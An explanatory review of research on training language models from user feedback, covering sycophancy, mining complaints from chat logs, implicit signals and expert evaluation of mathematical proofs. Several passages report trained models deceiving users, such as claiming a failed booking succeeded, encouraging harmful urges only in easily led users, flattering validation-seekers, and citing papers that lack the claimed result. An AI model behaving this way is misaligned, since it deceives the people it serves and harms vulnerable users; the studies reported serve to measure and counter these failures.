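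Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. The datasets differed most on unjustified moral or personal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This may be because people judge answers to their own questions more leniently, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so the effect of the gaps on model behaviour is unknown.

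Replacing people with an LLM judge does not necessarily remove the bias. The same researchers had a model write rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness. They had chosen these values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when trained on rubrics emphasising the opposite values. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

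Information about the user had a larger effect, even without further training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

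### Targeting the users who reward it

Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed, but the user did not see the error. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

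In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as the urge to take drugs. Only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to act on these urges, and their background descriptions hinted that they were easily led. The model learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such targeting is hard to detect because it hardly changes the average over all users. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

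The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped telling the lie and began, more subtly, to talk users out of travelling.

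Real users don't always show so clearly what they will reward. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't tell which users want validation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users, varying the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

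The original model sided with 34% of the writers who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this rate, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model still distinguished between writers who were at fault and those who weren't as well as before, but it was more likely to side with either group. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rate rose by 11 points among at-fault writers who asked the model to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't.

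When the training prompts stated what each user wanted, the model flattered mainly those who wanted validation, as in the earlier study. It told at least 96% of them that they were not at fault, whether or not they were. Together, the experiments suggest that a small group of users can affect everyone's answers when the model can't see what they want, and that the group can get much worse answers than other users when it can. Both experiments used simulated users, so they do not show how often this happens in real products.

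### The case for listening to users

User ratings also reveal failures. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and public complaints exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update after the company's own tests had missed it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users found ChatGPT's praise meaningless once they noticed how readily it agreed, while others valued the support.

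In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main methods for measuring sycophancy, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" to see whether it abandons a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the model's behaviour as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer may simply be unreliable, and one that adapts to a user may be personalising its help. Batzner and colleagues suggest a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that do not measure people's perceptions.

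Newer studies that do ask people give only partial support to user ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned about 400 people to different versions of GPT-5.4-mini for discussing policy or improving an email. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, this version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The instructions may also have changed the accurate version's tone, and people may have disliked that rather than its accuracy.

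Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a real product. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values, for example by confirming a user's claim that someone was persecuting them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

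### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Waiting before asking for a rating could help if people come to regret bad advice. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this. Approval was well below average in conversations where users had acted against their own values on the model's advice, often with signs of regret. But approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they had not realised the beliefs were false.

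Waiting a few weeks before asking users to rate an AI may not be enough either. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. Participants kept rating the sycophantic AI as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it, but those who used it ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Developers who collected later ratings of the AI would miss this harm unless they also asked about the rest of the user's life. Counting return visits would be worse, since the withdrawn GPT-4o update did well on that measure.

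Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. In the muscle example at β = 1, that penalty is about 0.65 points and brings agreement back from 45% to 30%. They prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but do not test it in training. In earlier experiments, other researchers reduced sycophancy by using a similar penalty to choose among several answers.

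The penalty is difficult to apply because it requires detecting when the user is wrong. Penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming true statements. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties for endorsing users, and the results varied between training runs. One version removed the unwanted endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in a third.

A developer can also limit how ratings are used in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper from Meta, reports that models predicting thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because users often gave a thumbs-up for flattering or friendly endings. Meta used the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. That is probably safer, but picking the highest-scoring of many answers can also amplify agreement, as the muscle example shows. Changing whose judgements count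 may be more effective, since the model of Zhang and colleagues did not become more indulgent when no validation-seekers took part. Because a company can't choose its users' motives, it can add labels from people who reward honest criticism.

The evidence is stronger for separate tests of behaviour, if they resemble the situations where flattery does harm. The standard benchmarks did not detect the changes found by Williams and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The Reddit posts revealed these changes because readers had already decided who was at fault, so the researchers could measure misplaced support separately from warmth. To detect targeting, a developer would also have to compare the answers given to different kinds of users, and such tests can only find problems that someone has thought to look for.

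Human reviewers can catch a problem before anyone has built a test for it, which is the argument for letting them block a release. The main evidence is the GPT-4o update, a single case that people remember because the reviewers were right. OpenAI has not said how often its testers object to updates that turn out to be harmless. Reviewers can also let a bad version through. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and it stayed in use because the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

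## Learning from what users say in conversation

A thumbs-down shows only that a user disliked an answer, while a reply such as "I said YES or NO only" also shows why. Users write such replies without being asked, because they want a better answer. Developers can search their conversation logs for them and train models on them.

### Finding feedback in chat logs

Most published research uses open conversation logs. WildChat has over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models and comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes WildChat as closer to everyday use, with longer conversations and more complex instructions. ShareLM combines several open collections like these.

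Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one turn. They removed those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained explicit feedback, which the researchers summarise as about 30%. They sorted the 101 pieces of feedback into five kinds:

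| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend heavily on how feedback is defined. Three studies of WildChat looked at the messages users send after their first one. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% expressed a clear opinion of the previous answer. The categories in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) imply about 38%. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 92% of the follow-ups. Their conversations were unusually long, and complaints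 become more frequent as a conversation goes on. It is also often unclear whether a message like "make it shorter" is a complaint or just the next step in the task. All three studies found very little praise.

Researchers use language models to search whole logs for feedback. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues described the five kinds of feedback to a model called Mixtral and asked it to quote any examples. It found 58 of the 101 cases they had labelled by hand and flagged 76 passages they had not labelled. On the full dataset, it flagged about 174,000 passages. If its error rate stayed the same, people would agree with only about 75,000 of them, although the researchers considered many of the false alarms debatable.

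They then trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. An annotator preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the original models had only been pretrained, so almost any sensible chat data might have helped. Praise is also an unreliable guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked models for going along with requests the models should have refused. Later methods rely mostly on complaints.

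### What one complaint can teach

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give a short example. A user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Four recent methods would use this complaint in different ways:

| Method | What it would learn from |
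|---|---|
| User-guided rewrites | A pair in which a rewritten answer, "YES", beats the original |
| DRIFT | A pair in which the latest policy's new attempt beats the original |
| WildReward | A rating of 2 out of 4 for the original |
| Self-distillation | A separate score for each word or piece of a word in the original |

### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had GPT-4o find follow-up messages that contained feedback. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then used the feedback to rewrite the answer. A reward model discarded rewrites that scored lower than the original, and another filter removed pairs of poor overall quality.

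The same Llama model wrote a "persona" for each user, a short summary of the preferences from their past conversations. One user might want statistics and another analogies. Training used DPO with the persona added to the prompt, so both probabilities in the DPO reward formula depend on the persona. The same answer can therefore have a high reward for one user and a low one for another.

A judge based on OpenAI's o3 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original replies to 100 WildChat users. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of comparisons. The trained model won 52.0%, or 54.9% when it also had the user's persona. Ten people also compared the trained model with the untrained one, and preferred the trained model 72.6% of the time.

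Most of this gain did not depend on the complaints. Jin and colleagues trained another model on rewrites produced without the original answer or the user's feedback, and it won 46.3%. The feedback therefore added 5.7 points to a gain of 13.8. On the helpfulness benchmark AlpacaEval 2, it added only half a point.

Filtering mattered much more. Without it, the gain on the WildChat test fell from about 23 points to 2.5. The filter used a reward model trained in the usual way, so the method still depends on ordinary preference data. Another weakness is that Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The users' complaints were about the original replies and may fit the replacements less well.

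DRIFT keeps the reply that the user actually disliked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used WildFeedback, a dataset of WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had estimated users' satisfaction. About 12% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. Training works as follows:

1. The policy trains on 491 conversations in which a revised answer satisfied a user who had disliked the first one.
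2. For each disliked reply, the current policy writes a new answer, with the complaint and an instruction to improve in its prompt.
3. DPO trains the policy to prefer the new answer to the disliked one.
4. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Two answers from the current policy can become very similar. Keeping a real failure as the rejected answer preserves the wide gap in quality that helped DPO in earlier experiments.

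DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, from 48.7 to 51.7. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after correcting for answer length. The first step, training on the 491 conversations alone, had already raised the corrected rate to 42.1%. The WildBench result is better evidence that the later rounds helped, because the first step raised that score only to 49.1.

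It is less clear how much the complaints contributed. The rejected replies came from older ChatGPT models, and Qwen may have improved just by learning to avoid their weaker style. Researchers could test this by replacing the rejected replies with ChatGPT replies that nobody had complained about.

### Turning reactions into a reward

*WildReward* trains a reward model on users' reactions. Peng and colleagues had a language model sort follow-up messages in WildChat into five levels of satisfaction, then discarded the neutral ones. This left 186,000 rated answers. An answer is rated 1 if the user rejected it, 2 if they corrected an error, 3 if they stayed engaged and 4 if they were clearly satisfied.

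Like Meta's hearts, these ratings apply to single answers rather than pairs. The reward model estimates the probabilities that the rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is 1 plus their sum. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

Users also complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 ratings that reflected such complaints, only 0.3% of the data. With the corrections, a 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred a refusal 90.4% of the time when a request was harmful, compared with 28.5% without them. But the corrections also made it worse at preferring a helpful answer when a request was harmless, with accuracy falling from 97.0% to 72.0%.

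On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge answers independently of their style, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, behind seven of the eight. Peng and colleagues then used it to choose the best and worst of several answers for DPO. A Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with fresh answers from the current policy, but only to 58.6 with answers generated in advance.

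For each request that had no useful follow-up, Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 answers, then used an existing reward model, given the user's persona, to pick the best and worst. The trained model won 51.3% of comparisons on the WildChat test, compared with 47.9% when the reward model was not given the persona.

Both studies also found that a variety of users helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, with the amount of data held roughly constant. Peng and colleagues likewise got better reward models from datasets with ten times as many users.

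### Rereading an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues dispense with the rewrites, the reward model and the sorting of messages. Their method, called self-distillation, runs the same model over its answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the user's next message added. It then compares the probabilities of each token:

score of a token = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

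Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. In the example about water, suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.6 and the comma after it a probability of 0.8. When the complaint is added to the model's input, these probabilities might become 0.9 and 0.05. "YES" then scores +0.41 and the comma −2.77, so the model learns to keep the answer and drop the explanation.

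If the next message is irrelevant, the probabilities barely change. In one example, a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the scores for the email were close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on randomly selected WildChat conversations instead, the larger model gained roughly half as much on AlpacaEval 2 and instruction following, and lost 0.6 points on the difficult prompts. The method can therefore work with unsorted data, but it works better when the conversations contain more feedback.

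The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model soon adapted. But the model would learn from a manipulative user in the same way, because the method cannot distinguish a fair correction from pressure to break a safety rule.

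### Does the content of feedback help?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each. One used the complaint, and the other started from scratch with only the user's original message. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate one set of replacements or the other. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on 500 of the longer, harder requests in WildBench. Each cell gives the score without the complaint, then with it:

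| Source of conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions but hurt in all four on the harder questions in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed. A model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

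Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the feedback helps but the LLM judges fail to detect the improvement. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations in ShareLM. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each revised the criticised answers, with and without the feedback. Another Gemini model, which could read the feedback, checked whether each revision had resolved the user's complaint.

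| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Complaints resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge prefers the revision made with feedback, when only that one resolved the complaint | 34% | 54% |

The last row comes from a separate comparison, in which the judge saw the two revisions but not the feedback. In 215 cases for Gemini 3 Flash, only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint. The judge preferred the other revision in 63% of these cases.

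The researchers suggest that models struggle to judge solutions to problems they cannot solve. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one fixed a known error. Gemini picked the correct revision 88% of the time when it could fix the error itself without help, and 72% when it needed feedback. The judges also seemed to favour improvements in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback.

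The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the table suggests. The model that checked the revisions was given the same feedback as the model that wrote them, so it mostly measured whether each revision did what the user had asked. Doing what the user asked does not always improve a response, because users can be wrong. A person also checked 63 of the model's judgments and agreed with them poorly (Cohen's kappa of 0.24). Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.24 means they agreed about 70% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be the person's mistakes rather than the model's.

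The same study has stronger evidence from planted errors. The researchers had a model make small changes to good answers, such as telling a programmer to import the wrong software library, and write feedback about each change. Here the check agreed well with people (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash, and by more than 30 percentage points for Qwen. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred it 55% of the time for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. So the blind spot is real, but it looks smaller when the correct answer is known.

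Qwen also fixed more of the planted errors when the feedback was more detailed. Telling it only that an answer was wrong raised the share it fixed by about 10 percentage points. Describing the problem raised that share by about 17 points, and explaining how to fix the problem raised it by about 32.

The 2026 study revised answers without training any models, so it does not directly overturn the result of Liu and colleagues. A general bias against feedback cannot explain their result, because the same GPT-4 judge gave higher scores to most of the feedback-trained models on MT-Bench. The bias would have to be stronger on WildBench, which is possible because WildBench is harder and judges seem least reliable on problems they cannot solve.

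The results may also differ because of how the feedback was filtered. The 2026 study used only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and a model put 48% of the feedback in this group. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues did not filter out such requests, and a model trained on them may learn to add things that most people don't want. To settle the dispute, researchers could train models on filtered and unfiltered feedback and compare them on problems whose answers software or specialists can check.

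Jin and colleagues came close to such a test by training a model on 10,000 flawed solutions to mathematics problems, with simulated users who pointed out which step was wrong. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the simulated users relied on people's earlier labels of each step, so their complaints were probably much more accurate than ordinary users' would be.

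### Signals from people who write nothing

Many users never comment on an answer, but they still read it and move the mouse. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked paid workers' mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where they were looking while they questioned language models on topics of their choice. The dataset covers 59 workers, who also said which answers they preferred.

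Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used their test data to help pick the 50 most useful measurements. With all the measurements, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data was most informative for long answers, because people had to move the mouse to scroll through them.

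Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with a version of DPO. A GPT-4.1-mini judge scored answers out of 10. Training on predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions from mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the second gain to 0.19.

Training on the workers' stated preferences gained only 0.11, although the mouse model predicted those preferences imperfectly. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which could give more weight to the mouse model's confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the stated preferences. The gain from the mouse model may therefore reflect how the labels were weighted more than what people want. A check with human judges covered only 30 prompts and one model, and it tested the version that included gaze.

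The method also can't replace an ordinary reward model, because a person has to read every answer before the method can score it. The researchers warn that their work could encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

### When learning on the job decays

Most of these studies train a model once or for a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) examined what happens when a model learns from its own work every night for weeks. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful, and regular exams scored it out of 100 on other shopping tasks.

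When the judge had access to the true outcomes, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, it improved quickly and then declined. In five runs of a year each where it also had access to the user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate small model judge success from users' reactions. The first version learned mainly from the *WildReward* data. It rated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, although the user was politely giving up. The second version learned from more varied data but still made this mistake with realistic simulated users. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night, when the shopping model trained on one to three failures that users had thanked it for. By then, the shopping model had almost stopped buying anything.

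The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the result with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after a single mistaken lesson. The four successful runs fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although nearly all their lessons were still correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons.

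Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The models were tiny and Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, so larger models with real users may be more robust. A large company would also have far more feedback each night, so one false lesson would matter less.

Another experiment used simulated customer service, where customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the model for. A judge that was better at reading reactions could not have prevented this, because the customers did not know that the model had failed. Wrongly accepted attempts were not the only problem, since even training on true outcomes lowered the overall score.

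## What mathematicians find when they test models in dialogue

A mathematician reading a model's proof can check each step, and in a dialogue can also ask why the model took it. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 this way. Those models are now outdated, but the study separated whether an answer is correct from whether it helps, two judgements that a preference label combines.

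### The CheckMate study

Collins and colleagues built a chat website called CheckMate and chose 54 theorems from ProofWiki, a collection of undergraduate-level mathematics. There were nine theorems from each of six topics, such as topology and number theory. Each volunteer picked a topic and then went through these steps:

1. They read a theorem and rated how confident they were of proving it alone.
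2. They asked a model for whatever help they wanted, for up to 20 exchanges, and stopped when they were satisfied or had given up.
3. They went back over the conversation and rated every answer from 0 to 6 for correctness and from 0 to 6 for helpfulness.
4. They did the same with the other two models, using a new theorem each time.
5. They reread all three conversations and ranked the models as assistants, with ties allowed.

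The site shuffled the order of the models and did not reveal which was which. The volunteers ranged from undergraduates to professors. The researchers asked those who already knew a proof to imagine what help they would want if they didn't. The resulting dataset, MathConverse, has 261 rated exchanges from 25 entries. The researchers stored no identifying details, so they can't be sure that the entries came from 25 different people.

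Participants preferred GPT-4 most often and never ranked it last. Each model got a different theorem, so any one person's ranking depends partly on which theorem was hardest. Shuffling evens this out over many people, but there were only 25 entries.

In more than 90% of opening messages, participants asked for a definition, asked a general question about the relevant mathematics, pasted in the whole problem or asked for help with a single step. Those with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem. From the second message on, participants more often corrected the model, asked why it had taken a step or asked what a symbol meant. Some of the most helpful answers were to requests for definitions.

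Corrections often failed. The model would apologise and then give another answer without the correction, sometimes several times in a row, until the person gave up. Collins and colleagues call these exchanges "frustration cycles". A log of such a conversation contains several bad answers and no good one to pair them with. Apologies also did not reliably indicate mistakes. In one conversation, GPT-4 apologised when an expert asked how certain it was, even though its answer was right.

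### Wrong but useful, correct but unhelpful

Ratings of correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated (0.83), so either one accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other. The true correlation may be weaker, since the same person gave both ratings at the same time.

Correctness and helpfulness ratings sometimes differed. One GPT-4 answer scored 2 for correctness, the rating for several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It outlined a correct proof and named the rank–nullity theorem, a standard result about how many dimensions a linear map preserves and how many it collapses to zero. A reader who knew how to apply the theorem could discard the faulty steps and keep the plan. Other answers scored 6 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, in some cases because they were long-winded.

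Suppose a labeller had to choose between a flawed outline, which scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, and a tedious proof, which scores 3 and 6. A preference pair would record only the choice, so the reward model's training data would not show which quality had decided it.

A flawed outline is useful only to someone who can spot the flaws. Some participants who doubted they could prove a theorem on their own rated a wrong answer as completely correct. Collins and colleagues therefore suggest that outside experts also grade the conversations.

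### Three experts question GPT-4

Three of the researchers also questioned GPT-4 without rating scales. William Hart, a number theorist, asked it to prove a formula with an endless series of nested square roots:

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …)))

Hart suggested removing the roots one at a time. Squaring both sides gives 9 = 1 + 2 × 4, so the second root must equal 4. Then 16 = 1 + 3 × 5, so the third must equal 5, and a pattern appears. GPT-4 tried this but made algebraic and numerical errors on every attempt. It also kept treating the expressions under the roots as identical. For example, it went from 3 = √A to 3 = √(1 + 2√A), although the right-hand side is then √7, or about 2.65. Hart concluded that high school algebra was often a bigger obstacle for GPT-4 than the depth of the mathematics.

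Wenda Li, who works on formal mathematics, altered familiar problems to see whether GPT-4 had only memorised the solutions. One was Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity has a probability of at most 1/k² of lying k or more standard deviations from its mean, for any positive k. After GPT-4 had given the standard argument, Li asked whether it still worked for particular values of k. GPT-4 correctly accepted √2 − 1 and the square of √2 − 2, which are both positive, and rejected √2 − 2, which is negative. Li took this as evidence of some understanding beyond memory.

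Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked for the boundary between problems that were easy for GPT-4 and those that were hard. GPT-4 had difficulty constructing examples. A mathematician would first work out what an example must look like, but GPT-4 tended to name one immediately and then justify it, often with obvious flaws. Published mathematics also usually gives the example first and the justification second, so GPT-4 may have copied the style of the finished text without the reasoning that came before it. Asking GPT-4 for a strategy first helped only a little.

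Even GPT-4's correct answers could be laborious. When Gowers asked for a network of eight points with three links each, it would typically list each point's neighbours in turn and state that there were three. It was good at differentiating functions, however. Gowers suggested that its training text contained many more worked examples of differentiation than of arithmetic.

A rating of 2 would not distinguish Hart's case from Gowers's, but they call for different remedies. More practice at algebra or access to a calculator might help in Hart's case, while rewarding the model for planning before it answers might help in Gowers's. The experts could find these causes because they chose each question based on the model's last answer, much as active learning uses a formula to choose what to ask next.

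This kind of probing can't show how common a weakness is, because the three experts chose their own problems, knew they were talking to GPT-4 and may have looked for faults they expected. The ratings are also limited, since 261 exchanges from 25 entries contain much less information than 261 independent ones. Collins and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so it is unknown how much such data would improve one.

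### Referees for research mathematics

Later studies mostly had experts grade finished proofs, and the results improved quickly. In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* tested eleven reasoning models on the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and most earned less than 5%. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that by July, a general-purpose OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 of 42 points.

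Olympiad problems have known solutions, so mathematicians turned to their own unpublished research. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions that they had already answered privately. Anyone could try them for a week, and nobody checked how much help the models received. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts. Grading was harder than expected. Abouzaid told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that the models made mistakes no person who understood the words would make.

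In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fixed both problems by running the tests themselves and recruiting 30 referees. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. At least two referees reviewed each of the 39 solutions, which were labelled with animal code names. As at a journal, referees could judge a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and saw no need to check the repair.

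For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed. One solution, to a problem about random processes, used a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The referees often noticed that the AI proofs explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A reader who takes detail as a sign of care could easily miss such a gap.

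The verdicts also combined qualities that CheckMate had kept separate. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz by adapting a proof he had published for a related one. Two of them did not cite that paper, and one of those two followed parts of it line by line, including the labels. All three still received a grade of "minor revisions", because the rules did not allow a lower grade for a correct and comprehensible proof.

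In the next round, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that a harness called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Its main model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved seven on its own for $36, so each of the two extra problems cost over $900. Both systems solved two more problems than their counterparts had in the second batch, but each batch uses new problems, so some of that gain could come from easier ones.

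Correctness had improved faster than the writing. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Such solutions resemble the CheckMate answers that were correct but unhelpful, though they address research problems.

The October round also gave negative marks for wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for submitting nothing. As with Cursor's broken tool calls, a system therefore scores higher by not answering when it would probably be wrong. Here that is the desired behaviour, because each wrong proof takes up several experts' time. Siege, Anthropic's harness, solved three problems and declined to answer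 five.

### Models as referees

LLM judges are much cheaper than a meeting of 30 mathematicians. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared three inexpensive models with experts on 435 AI-written proofs, mostly of competition problems. The experts passed only about 22% of the proofs, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with them about 78% of the time. That judge's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0, compared with 0.61 to 0.73 for the three models. But the models had ranked in the reverse order on another collection, so a developer can't assume that a judge that does well on one set of proofs will do well on the next.

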